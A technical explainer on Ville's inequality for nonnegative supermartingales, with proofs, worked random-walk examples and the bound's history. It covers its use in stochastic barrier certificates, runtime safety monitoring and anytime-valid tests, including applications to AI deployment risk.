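# Ville's inequality in barrier certificates and anytime-valid statistics

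## The question and the probability terms it needs

Ville's inequality is a theorem about random quantities that change over time. If such a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, the inequality bounds the chance that it ever reaches a given high level, however long it runs. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved it in 1939. Control theorists use it to bound the chance that a system subject to random disturbances ever becomes unsafe. Statisticians use it to build tests and confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how often they look at the data.

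The safety problem concerns a system with no fixed end date, such as the controller of a power grid or a software agent that takes requests around the clock. The system's state at each moment is, in practice, a list of numbers that describe it. The safe set consists of the states that engineers allow. Random disturbances keep changing the state. The escape probability is the probability that the state ever leaves the safe set, and whoever is responsible for the system wants a number ε that this probability does not exceed.

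*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies this problem for systems whose next state is a known function of the present state and a random disturbance. It describes safety for all time as considerably harder to establish than safety up to a chosen end time. A guarantee with an end time only has to cover finitely many steps, and it depends on the number of steps. A guarantee for all time needs one bound that covers every step at once, and a finite set of recorded disturbances does not provide such a bound by itself.

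### Why adding up a risk per step fails

A simple way to bound the chance of escape over n steps is to bound the chance on each step by some small r and add these bounds, which gives a total of n times r. If r is one in a million, the chance of escape over a thousand steps is at most one in a thousand, which may be acceptable. But after a million steps, which take under twelve days at one step a second, the bound reaches 1 and gives no information, since every probability is at most 1.

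Suppose that every step carries the same risk r of escape, whatever happened before it. The exact probability of staying safe for n steps is then (1 − r)^n. If r is one in a million, this is about 37 percent after a million steps. For any fixed r above zero, it tends to zero as n grows, so the probability of eventually escaping is 1. Making each step ten times safer doesn't change that limit, but the same total risk takes roughly ten times as long to build up.

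The same arithmetic applies to language models as the number of queries grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a model that answers n queries and fails if even one output is bad, such as working instructions for making chlorine gas. Deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than testing, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a failure probability from 9,000 responses per model and multiplies it by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of failures. If the true rate were one in a million, 9,000 responses would contain no failure about 99 percent of the time, but a service answering a hundred million queries a day would average a hundred failures daily.

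The total stays small if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1/100 on the first step and halves with each later step, the total never exceeds 1/50. But an average failure rate measured in testing is not evidence that the risk shrinks this way. Another option is to bound the risk over a fixed number of steps instead of over all time. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), for example, bounds the probability that a software agent enters an unsafe state within the next k steps. This suits a task of known length but gives no bound for an unlimited future.

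A gambling game shows another way to handle unlimited time. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads doubles the money and tails ends the game. After ten tosses the gambler has £1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and nothing otherwise, so the average is still £1, as it is after every toss. The chance that the gambler ever holds £1,024 is 1/1,024, even with no limit on the number of tosses. The bound doesn't grow with time because each toss changes the average by zero, whereas adding a positive constant r at every step would eventually exceed any limit.

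Ville's inequality extends this from one game to every nonnegative process that does not rise on average. To apply it to safety, control theorists look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is small where the system starts, is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe, and does not rise on average as the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reduces a claim about the whole future to a condition on a single step. The condition has to hold from every safe state, which can be hard to check, but it does not involve an end time.

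### The example walk

A random process is a sequence of random quantities, one for each moment. A very simple one, called the example walk here, is enough to illustrate most of the theory. It is an integer x_t that starts at 0. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.4 and falls by 1 with probability 0.6, independently of earlier steps. It is unsafe at 10, so the safe set is every integer up to 9.

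The walk cannot reach 10 in nine steps. It can in ten, but only by rising every time, which has probability 0.4^10, or about 0.0001. Within twelve steps the probability is about 0.00036, because the walk can now fall once in its first ten steps and still reach 10. The probability never decreases as the horizon lengthens, and its limit is the escape probability. A table of finite horizons, however long, does not show what that limit is.

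Adding up a worst-case risk per step gives a poor bound for this walk. From 9, the next step leaves the safe set with probability 0.4, so 0.4 is the smallest r that covers every safe state, and the sum exceeds 1 at the third step. From 8 or lower, the risk on the next step is zero. The overall risk therefore depends on how often the walk reaches 9, and a useful bound has to account for the walk's tendency to move away from the edge, since falls are more likely than rises.

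### Averages given the history

The history at time t is everything an observer knows by then. For the example walk it is the path x_0, x_1, ..., x_t. Mathematicians write it F_t and call the growing sequence of histories a filtration. The conditional expectation of a future quantity given the history, written E[ · | F_t], is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability in light of what the observer knows. If the walk stands at 4, the next value is 5 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.6, so the conditional expectation is 3.8. The walk will never be at 3.8, of course; the number is an average over possible futures. In general

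E[x_{t+1} | F_t] = 0.4(x_t + 1) + 0.6(x_t − 1) = x_t − 0.2.

The formula uses only the present position. A Markov process is one whose future depends on the past only through the present state, and much of the work on barrier certificates concerns such processes.

A process is a martingale if its expected next value, given the history, always equals its present value. The wealth of the gambler with the fair coin is a martingale. A process is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given the history, is always at most its present value, so every martingale is also a supermartingale. Despite the prefix, a supermartingale stays level or goes down on average. The example walk is a supermartingale that loses 0.2 per step on average. It can still rise for a long stretch, because the definition restricts only the expected next value.

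Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot on a hill, whose average progress depends on its position. The robot starts at distance 10 from its target and at each step either moves 0.01 closer or slips 0.01 back. On level ground it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. Between distances 7 and 3 the ground may slope, which makes slips more likely, most of all at 5. If the slope raises the probability of a slip at 5 from 0.25 to 0.35, the distance there falls by only 0.003 on average. The distance is still a supermartingale, but the certificate in their example requires an average fall of at least 0.005 wherever the robot has not yet arrived, so its condition fails even though the robot still gets closer on average.

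Whether a process is a supermartingale depends on its probabilities and on what the history includes. If the example walk rose with probability 0.6, its expected next value would be x_t + 0.2. It could still produce the same path of integers, but it would rise on average and so would not be a supermartingale. If a gambler already knows how the next toss will land, the expected next wealth given that knowledge is either double the present wealth or zero, so the game is no longer a martingale with respect to what the gambler knows.

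Ville's inequality also requires a process that never falls below zero. The simplest of the betting systems that gave martingales their name, popular in eighteenth-century France, shows why. The gambler doubles the stake after every loss, so the first win recovers all the losses plus the original stake. With a fair coin and unlimited credit, the gambler's wealth, measured in units of the original stake, is a martingale that starts at 0 and reaches 1 with probability 1, but the debt along the way has no limit. Requiring nonnegativity excludes such cases. The example walk also takes negative values, so the inequality does not apply to it directly, and one first has to find a suitable nonnegative function of the walk's position.

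### Stopping times

A stopping time is a moment set by a rule that requires no knowledge of the future, so at each time t, the history up to t determines whether the moment has come. The first time the walk reaches 10 is a stopping time, but the time at which the walk is at its highest is not, because an observer can't tell whether it will go higher later. If the moment never comes, the stopping time is infinity.

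Escape fits this description. If τ is the first time the state lies outside the safe set, the escape probability is the probability that τ is finite. In the form Wu and colleagues use, the system is safe at level ε if it stays in the safe set at all times with probability at least 1 − ε, or equivalently, if τ is finite with probability at most ε.

The time when a researcher stops collecting data is often a stopping time too. Suppose a researcher looks at the results every week and publishes as soon as they seem convincing. The history up to that week determines the decision, so the rule gives a valid stopping time, but many ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee under it.

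A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the statistician tries to refute. For the example walk it might be "the probability of a rise is 0.4". The weaker claim "the probability of a rise is at most 0.4" is a composite null hypothesis, because many probability laws satisfy it. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects a true null hypothesis. The statistician sets a maximum chance of a false alarm, called the level α and often 5 percent. An ordinary test keeps to this level for one look at the data, at a time chosen beforehand. If someone runs twenty such tests on separate batches of data, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. This chance tends to 1 as the number of batches grows, just as a fixed risk per step accumulates over an unlimited number of steps.

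### World models, and where two fields meet

Any statement about an escape probability depends on a model of how the system and its surroundings behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches to AI safety in which such a model is central. These approaches have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the example walk, the world model is the rule with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the specification might be "the walk reaches 10 with probability at most ε", and the verifier has to prove that bound.

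The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the real probability of a rise is 0.5, the walk reaches 10 with probability 1, so a correct proof about the 0.4 walk gives no protection.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work in this direction since 2024. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, lists barrier functions and a type of supermartingale among the certificates that the programme's tools should be able to express. It also includes run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international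 agreement on this less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme has turned towards general verification tools and their use in cybersecurity, because frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected.

Stochastic control, the study of how to steer systems subject to chance, is used to prove bounds from a world model, and sequential statistics is used to check the model against observations that arrive one after another. Giacobbe and colleagues combine the two in a monitor that watches a running system for evidence that its certificate no longer holds. As long as the certificate is valid, the probability of the monitor ever raising an alarm must stay below a chosen level. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) likewise tests the null hypothesis that the barrier does not drift upward in expectation, and gathers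 the evidence against it in an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid at every stopping time. Control theorists want a small probability that the state ever leaves the safe set, and statisticians want a small probability that a test ever gives a false alarm. Because both probabilities cover an unlimited number of steps, a fixed allowance of risk per step doesn't work, but a nonnegative supermartingale can be used instead.

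## Ville's inequality, its proof and when it is exact

Let M_t be a supermartingale that never falls below zero. Ville's inequality states that for every level c above zero,

P(M_t ≥ c at some time t) ≤ M_0/c.

A process that starts at 1 therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long it runs. If the starting value is random, its mean replaces M_0 in the bound. The bound stays the same even if the steps depend on one another, differ in size and follow different rules at different times.

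### The proof

The proof uses Markov's inequality, P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c, which holds for any nonnegative random variable X and any c > 0. For example, if X has mean 10, it is at least 100 with probability at most 1/10. If the probability were higher, the cases where X is at least 100 would alone contribute more than 10 to the mean, and the other cases couldn't reduce it because X is never negative.

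The average of a supermartingale is at most M_0 at every time, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the process is at or above c at a given step, such as step 100, is at most M_0/c. This bound does not cover a process that reached c at step 60 and fell back below it by step 100. Adding the bounds for n steps would cover that case, but their sum, n times M_0/c, grows without limit as n increases. *A generalisation of Ville's inequality to monotonic lower bounds and thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2026) describes Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's that includes a search over time steps and keeps the same relation between level and probability.

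The proof extends the bound from one time to all times by stopping the process when it first reaches c. Let τ be the first time at which M_t ≥ c, or infinity if that never happens. The stopped process follows M_t until τ and then keeps the value M_τ, so its value after n steps is M_min(τ,n). If M_t has reached c by step n, the stopped process is at or above c at step n, so Markov's inequality only needs to be applied at that step.

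The stopped process does not rise on average. Just before each step, the history already determines whether the process has frozen. If it has, the next change is zero. If it has not, the next change is that of M_t, whose average is at most zero. Adding the changes over n steps gives

E[M_min(τ,n)] ≤ M_0.

Now apply Markov's inequality to this stopped value. It is at least c if τ ≤ n, and at least zero otherwise, so

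c × P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[M_min(τ,n)] ≤ M_0.

The bound M_0/c does not depend on n. As n grows, P(τ ≤ n) rises towards P(τ < ∞), the probability of ever reaching c, so this limit is also at most M_0/c.

*Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) proves the inequality in fewer lines by citing the optional stopping theorem, a general result about the expected value of a supermartingale at a stopping time. The argument above uses only finite sums and one limit at the end.

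### What goes wrong without the assumptions

The example walk can reach 10 by rising ten times in a row, but applying Ville's inequality directly to it at level 10 would give a bound of 0/10 = 0. The error comes from using Markov's inequality when many paths are far below zero, because their negative values cancel the contribution of the paths that reach 10 in the average.

If the process has a known floor at −k, adding k makes it nonnegative, and the bound becomes (M_0 + k)/(c + k). For example, a fair walk that starts at 0, rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, and stops on reaching 10 or −k will reach 10 first with probability exactly k/(k + 10). This probability is 50 percent when k is 10 and 99 percent when k is 990. The bound weakens as the floor drops, and there is no bound without a floor, which is why the gambler with unlimited credit can be sure of winning.

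The requirement that the process not rise on average matters just as much. The process 2^x_t is nonnegative and starts at 1, but one step of the example walk multiplies it on average by 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 1.1, so it is not a supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality anyway would give an escape probability of at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent, but the true value is about 1.7 percent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected bound for nonnegative processes that rise on average. It adds the total expected rise before stopping to the starting value. If the expected rise is at most r on each step, the bound over n steps is (M_0 + r × n)/c, which again grows with time until it guarantees nothing.

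### The example walk

The example walk needs a nonnegative function, and a natural candidate is z^x_t for some number z above 1. Each step multiplies it by z with probability 0.4 and by 1/z with probability 0.6, so it is a martingale if 0.4z + 0.6/z = 1. The solutions are z = 1, which makes the function constant, and z = 1.5.

The process 1.5^x_t starts at 1. The walk reaches 10 exactly when this process reaches 1.5^10, or about 57.7. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening is at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent.

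The chance that the walk reaches 10 is about 1.1 percent within 50 steps and 1.6 percent within 100, already close to the upper bound of 1.73 percent. If the walk keeps running after it reaches 10, the chance that it is at 10 or above at step 100 is only about 0.17 percent. Markov's inequality at that fixed time gives a bound of 1.73 percent, about ten times too high. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for the chance of ever reaching 10, which is exactly that probability.

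To see why, look again at the stopped process. Because 1.5^x_t is a martingale, the average of its stopped version stays at exactly 1. The walk moves one unit at a time, so it can't jump over 10, and every path that has reached 10 contributes exactly 57.7. Hence, after n steps,

1 = 57.7 × P(τ ≤ n) + (average contribution of the paths that have not reached 10).

A path that never reaches 10 drifts down by 0.2 per step in the long run, so 1.5^x_t tends to zero. Before a path reaches 10, this value is at most 1.5^9, about 38, so rare large values can't stop the average from tending to zero. The last term therefore tends to zero as n grows, which leaves P(τ < ∞) = 1/57.7.

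A separate calculation confirms the answer. Let h be the probability that the walk ever gets one unit above its current position. The walk either rises on the next step, with probability 0.4, or falls, with probability 0.6, and then has to climb two units, which it does with probability h². So h = 0.4 + 0.6h², which gives h = 2/3 or h = 1. Ville's inequality for level 1 excludes h = 1, so the probability of ever climbing ten units is (2/3)^10.

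### Where the slack comes from

In most applications the bound is larger than the true probability. De la Peña and colleagues account for the whole difference by keeping every term that the usual proof discards. For a process that starts at 1 they obtain

1 = c × P(τ ≤ n) + V + D + R.

V is the expected overshoot, the average amount by which the process exceeds c when it first gets there, counted as zero on paths that have not reached c. D is the expected decrease, the total of the average falls in the process before it reaches c. R is the remainder, the average value at step n of the paths that have not reached c, with all other paths counted as zero. The derivation computes the expected value of the stopped process in two ways. It is 1 − D, since only the average falls reduce it. It is also c × P(τ ≤ n) + V + R, where the first two terms come from paths that have reached c and R comes from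 those that have not.

The three extra terms are nonnegative, so dropping them gives Ville's inequality. The identity also holds over an infinite horizon, with each term replaced by its limit. This requires no further condition, because a path that has not reached c has a value below c.

A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin can overshoot a target. The bound on the chance of ever holding £1,000 is 1/1,000, but the actual chance is 1/1,024, because the gambler's wealth goes from £512 straight to £1,024. In *Proof of Ville's inequality*, Ramdas corrects for overshoot by dividing the usual bound by the average ratio of the value reached to the level. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in discrete time and treats overshoot as a minor effect. Overshoot is minor for processes that move in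 small steps relative to their size.

An average fall can loosen the bound far more. In the example walk, each step multiplies 1.2^x_t on average by 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.98, so 1.2^x_t is a valid supermartingale, but the bound it gives is 1/1.2^10, or about 16 percent, more than nine times the true probability. The table compares this with the exact case and four other processes. Three of these four come from de la Peña and colleagues: a game that doubles the gambler's money with probability 1/4 and otherwise takes all of it, a process that jumps once to a random point between 0 and 2 and stays there, and a process that jumps once to 4, 1 or 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

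| Process | Level c | Bound | True probability | c × probability | Overshoot V | Decrease D | Remainder R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example walk, 1.5^x_t | 57.7 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example walk, 1.2^x_t | 6.19 | 16.2% | 1.7% | 0.107 | 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Fair double-or-nothing | 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubling with probability 1/4 | 4 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
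| One jump to between 0 and 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One jump to 4, 1 or 0 | 3 | 33.3% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A better choice of function can remove the average fall, as 1.5^x_t does for the walk. If a remainder shrinks with time, the process hasn't run for long enough, but if it never shrinks, some paths settle at a positive value below c. When every path stays above a known positive floor, subtracting the floor recovers part of the loss. De la Peña and colleagues give the example of a process that starts at 1 and never goes below 1/2, whose chance of reaching 2 is at most 1/3, compared with the ordinary bound of 1/2.

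In continuous time, a process whose path has no jumps cannot overshoot a level. Ville's inequality is then exact for a martingale whose value tends to zero on paths that never reach the level, a condition given by de la Peña and colleagues. Ramdas's note states the result for every martingale with continuous paths, but the condition is needed, because a process that stays at 1 forever is such a martingale and never reaches 2. The standard example of exactness is exp(λB_t − λ²t/2), where B_t is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a fair walk, and λ is any nonzero constant. With λ = 1, it reaches 20 with probability exactly 1/20. If the process also decays at a rate of 1/2 per unit of time, that probability drops to 1/400, though Ville's inequality still gives a bound of 1/20.

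The identity also turns a calculation over finitely many steps into a bound for all time. The chance of ever reaching c is at least P(τ ≤ n) and at most P(τ ≤ n) + R/c, where R is the remainder at step n. For the example walk with the poor choice 1.2^x_t, the chance of reaching 10 within 100 steps is 1.6 percent, and R/c is about the same. The escape probability is therefore at most 3.2 percent, compared with the bound of 16 percent from Ville's inequality alone. The calculation must be exact or have its own error bound. De la Peña and colleagues caution that if averages over simulated paths replace the true expectations, the two limits are only estimates and may fail to enclose the true value.

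### Floors and levels that move

The floor and the level have been constant so far. Koolen and colleagues let the floor fall and the level rise over time. Their process stays above −f(t) and has to reach g(t), where neither f nor g ever decreases. They prove that the probability of ever reaching the level is at most

1 − [(g(0) − M_0)/(g(0) + f(0))] × product over t = 1, 2, ... of [(g(t) + f(t − 1))/(g(t) + f(t))].

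With f = 0 and g = c, every factor in the product is 1 and the formula reduces to M_0/c.

No smaller bound holds in general, because Koolen and colleagues construct a martingale, which they call the Floor-Hugger, that attains this one. It stays at the floor until the floor drops, then either jumps to the current level or drops with the floor. The martingale property fixes the probability of the jump as the size of the drop divided by the new distance between floor and level. With a constant floor, the worst case is a single attempt that ends either at the level or at the floor, which is why Ville's inequality gives the same bound as Markov's. Each drop in the floor allows another attempt, which raises the total probability of reaching the level.

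The example walk falls by at most 1 per step, so it stays above the floor −t. Its level is always 10. The product of the first n factors is then 10/(10 + n), which tends to zero, so the bound is 1. Even the extended inequality therefore gives no useful bound when applied to the walk's position, and the transformation to 1.5^x_t is still necessary. The bound can be below 1 if the level rises fast enough. For example, if the level is (t + 10)² − t, which starts at 100, the product tends to 10/11, and a supermartingale that starts at 0 and stays above the same floor ever reaches the level with probability at most 1/11. Koolen and colleagues show more generally that their bound becomes 1 if the floor falls without limit and the level grows no faster than in proportion to it.

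The extension is in principle no more powerful than the original. To prove it, Koolen and colleagues combine the process, the floor and the level into a new nonnegative supermartingale that is at least 1 whenever the original process reaches its level, then apply Ville's inequality. They found this supermartingale only after they worked out the worst case, and they doubt that anyone would have guessed it. They apply the extension to confidence bounds for an average that hold at every sample size.

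### From random sequences to martingales

Ville was working on the foundations of probability. In 1919 Richard von Mises had proposed to build the subject on individual random sequences, which he called collectives. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen explain his definition in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*. In a collective of ones and zeros, the proportion of ones had to converge to a limit, and it had to converge to the same limit in any subsequence picked by a rule that uses only earlier terms. The sequence 101010... fails the second condition, because taking every second term gives only ones or only zeros. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist if only countably many selection rules are allowed.

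Ville heard Wald present this work in Vienna in 1935 and found a gap in it. For any countable list of selection rules, some sequence passes every test on the list even though its proportion of ones approaches 1/2 only from above. In fair coin tossing this has probability zero, since the proportion should keep crossing 1/2. A selection rule corresponds to a gambler who can only choose which tosses to bet on. Ville recalled in his 1955 *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* that he closed the gap by letting the gambler vary the stakes as well. The gambler starts with one unit of money and never stakes more than he has. For any event of probability zero, Ville found a strategy whose winnings grow without limit if the event happens.

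Ville transferred the word "martingale" from the betting strategy to the gambler's capital. At even odds, the capital before a toss is the average of its two possible values afterward, which is the simplest case of the modern definition. Ville's inequality implies that any strategy in a fair game multiplies the starting capital by c with probability at most 1/c. Ville also proved converse results, which derive betting strategies from improbable events.

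Few people noticed Ville's work at the time. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand the theory, and Ville could defend his thesis only in March 1939, after his supervisor, Maurice Fréchet, had insisted on more analysis. Joseph Doob reviewed the book that year and later made martingales a central part of modern probability theory, giving Ville full credit for the concept. According to *Jean Ville's recollections, in 1984 and 1985, concerning his work on martingales* (Crépel, 2009), others, including Sergei Bernstein and Paul Lévy, had already proved results now recognised as martingale theorems. But Ville's thesis appears to be the first work to contain the definition, the name and a limit theorem together. The name "Ville's inequality" is much more recent.

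## Barrier certificates and escape from a known model

Applying Ville's inequality to a system requires a function of its state that behaves as 1.5^x_t does for the example walk. Such functions come from stability theory. To show that an undisturbed system settles down, engineers find a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function of the state that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Random disturbances can push the state away from where it would settle, so usually no function is sure to fall at every step. Harold Kushner, a control theorist at Brown University, worked out what follows if the function merely does not rise on average.

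The standard reference is Kushner's *Stochastic stability and control* (1967). *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) is a short summary that contains the main result. Let V be a nonnegative function whose expected value after one step, from any state x, is at most V(x). Then, by Ville's inequality, the probability that V(x_t) ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x_0)/λ. The condition only needs to hold at states where V is below λ.

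In Kushner's example, a controller reads the state at random moments and holds its response until the next reading, so each step multiplies the state's deviation from rest by a random factor. Suppose the deviation doubles with probability 0.2 and halves with probability 0.8. Its average then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, so V(x) = |x| meets the condition, and the probability that a deviation of 1 ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent. The square |x|² stays level on average, so it also meets the condition, and it lowers the bound to 1 percent. The cube rises on average, so it does not. Kushner observes that the fastest-growing function that still meets the condition tends to give the best bound. The true probability is 1/256, or about 0.4 percent, which is below the 1 percent bound because the deviation jumps from 8 to 16 and so must reach 16 to pass 10.

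### Three conditions and a frozen process

Kushner wanted to know whether a system stays near its resting point. Safety only requires that the system avoid unsafe states, just as a car may move anywhere on the road as long as it does not leave it. In 2004 Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas adapted the method to this question, using functions they called barrier certificates. In a system without randomness, a barrier certificate is at most zero wherever the system can start, above zero on every unsafe state, and never increases along a path, so no path can reach an unsafe state. In a random system some paths may reach one, and the certificate bounds the probability that this happens. Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) describes this as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on that probability. The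 three researchers' journal article, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), covers both kinds of system.

For systems that move in steps, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state x;
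- E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t = x] ≤ B(x) at every safe state x.

The third is the drift condition. If all three hold, the escape probability is at most B(x_0). For the example walk, B(x) = 1.5^(x − 10) meets all three. It equals 1 at 10, and the bound is 1.7 percent when the walk starts at 0, 13 percent when it starts at 5 and 67 percent when it starts at 9.

As in the proof of Ville's inequality, freeze the system at τ, here the first time the state is unsafe. The drift condition covers every step before τ, so the value of B along the frozen path is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at B(x_0). A path that escapes freezes at an unsafe state, where B is at least 1. Ville's inequality for level 1 then gives

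P(τ < ∞) ≤ B(x_0).

Without the freeze, the drift condition would also have to hold at unsafe states, where it is often false. Suppose the example walk rises at every step after reaching 10. B then grows by half at each step, so B(x_t) is no longer a supermartingale. But the chance of reaching 10 is unchanged, and the frozen process still gives the right bound. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) freezes the process in this way, so the controller has to meet its condition only inside the safe set.

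What the bound covers depends on where the process is frozen. Prajna freezes it when the state leaves a bounded region that contains the unsafe set. A path that leaves through a part of the region's edge outside the unsafe set freezes there and never counts as unsafe, so a bound on all escapes requires treating the whole edge as unsafe. A system that moves in steps can also jump past the edge, so B must be at least 1 everywhere it might land beyond it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that B need only be defined on the safe set and the states the system can reach from it in one step.

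### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next step, so the drift condition concerns a rate of change. Prajna considers systems of the form dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dw, where f is the steady part of the motion, w is Brownian motion and g sets the strength of the noise. The generator, written A, gives the rate at which the average of B changes when the system is at x:

AB(x) = limit as t → 0 of (E[B(x_t) | x_0 = x] − B(x))/t.

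If x is a single number, this works out to

AB(x) = f(x)B′(x) + ½g(x)²B″(x).

The first term is the change in B caused by the steady motion along its slope. The second comes from the noise, which pushes the state up and down equally often. Where B curves upward, the increases in B outweigh the decreases, so noise alone raises the average of B.

The drift condition becomes AB(x) ≤ 0. By Dynkin's formula, the expected change in B over any period is the expected integral of AB along the path, so B does not rise on average. The rest of the proof is the same as before. The theorem assumes that B is twice continuously differentiable, the region is bounded, and f and g are bounded and do not change too abruptly.

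For a continuous version of the example walk, take f = −0.2 and g = 1, and let B(x) = e^(0.4(x − 10)). The steady motion contributes −0.08B and the noise contributes 0.08B, so AB is zero and B is a martingale. The probability of ever reaching 10 from 0 is at most e^(−4), or about 1.8 percent. The argument works even though the state can fall without limit, because B stays between 0 and 1 below level 10.

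### When the drift condition almost holds

Many well-controlled systems have no useful certificate of this kind. Suppose the safe set is closed and bounded and B is continuous, so that B has a minimum on the safe set, and suppose this minimum is below 1. From a state where B equals this minimum, the next value of B cannot be lower, so the drift condition requires it to be the same, with probability 1. The same holds at every later step, so a system that starts in such a state never leaves the safe set. If disturbances can drive the system out from every state in the safe set, B must therefore be at least 1 throughout the set, and the bound gives no information.

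This rules out bounded safe sets with unbounded noise. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a disturbance large enough to push the system out in a single step will occur sooner or later. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an extreme case in which the next state is the controller's choice plus a normally distributed disturbance of variance 1, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Even the best choice, zero, fails about 32 percent of the time at every step. For the same reason, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for all time only when the disturbances are bounded, and fixes an end time when they are unbounded.

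The example walk avoids the problem because its safe set has no lower bound. B approaches zero as the walk falls but never reaches a minimum, so even unbounded noise is acceptable. If each step is normally distributed with mean −0.2 and variance 1, e^(0.4(x − 10)) is again a martingale until the walk escapes, and the escape probability from 0 is at most 1.8 percent.

If the walk has a floor at −5, so that a step down from −5 leaves it there, its escape probability is 1. It keeps returning from the floor until it reaches 10, which takes about 6,400 steps on average. The old certificate, 1.5^(x − 10), fails only at −5, where its expected next value is 20 percent above its present value, an increase of just 0.00046.

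A bound for a limited time is still possible. Let c now stand for the most that B can rise on average in one step from any safe state. If B is nonnegative and at least 1 on unsafe states, as before, then

P(escape within T steps) ≤ B(x_0) + cT.

The proof adds an allowance c(T − t) to B(x_t) for the rises still to come. At each step before escape, B(x_t) rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by exactly c, so their sum is a supermartingale until escape. The sum starts at B(x_0) + cT and is nonnegative up to time T, so Ville's inequality for level 1 gives the bound. After T the allowance is negative, and the argument no longer works.

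With the floor at −5, the bound is 6.3 percent after 100 steps and 47 percent after 1,000, and it reaches 1 after about 2,150. With the floor at −20, c is about one in a million and the bound is 1.8 percent after 1,000 steps, though it still reaches 1 before a million steps. A smaller c keeps the bound below 1 for longer, but the bound eventually reaches 1 for any c above zero.

Finite-time bounds of this kind go back to Kushner's *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (1966). Kushner's work lacked a general procedure for finding good functions, which Steinhardt and Tedrake set out to supply in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. They needed the relaxed condition because a robot's sensors and motors remain noisy even when it is at rest. They also replaced polynomial functions with exponential ones, which grow faster and therefore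 give stronger bounds. One of their examples is a pendulum balanced upright, which fails if it tilts by more than 30 degrees at any time in an hour, or 360,000 steps. For a pendulum that starts upright and still, the values they report give a bound of about 0.03 percent on the probability of failure. The bound grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 100 percent after about 138 days.

The linear growth is partly a weakness of the formula. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that Kushner also derived a version in which the guaranteed probability of staying safe decays exponentially, and so never reaches zero. Letting the function change with time can also improve a finite-time bound. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) does this for continuous-time systems with a controller.

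### Control barrier functions and the factor a

Roboticists often measure safety in the opposite direction, with a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance between a robot and an obstacle. A controller uses h as a control barrier function if it always chooses an action that keeps the next value of h at least a times its current value, for some fixed a between 0 and 1. It can do this by choosing the action closest to its planned one that meets this condition.

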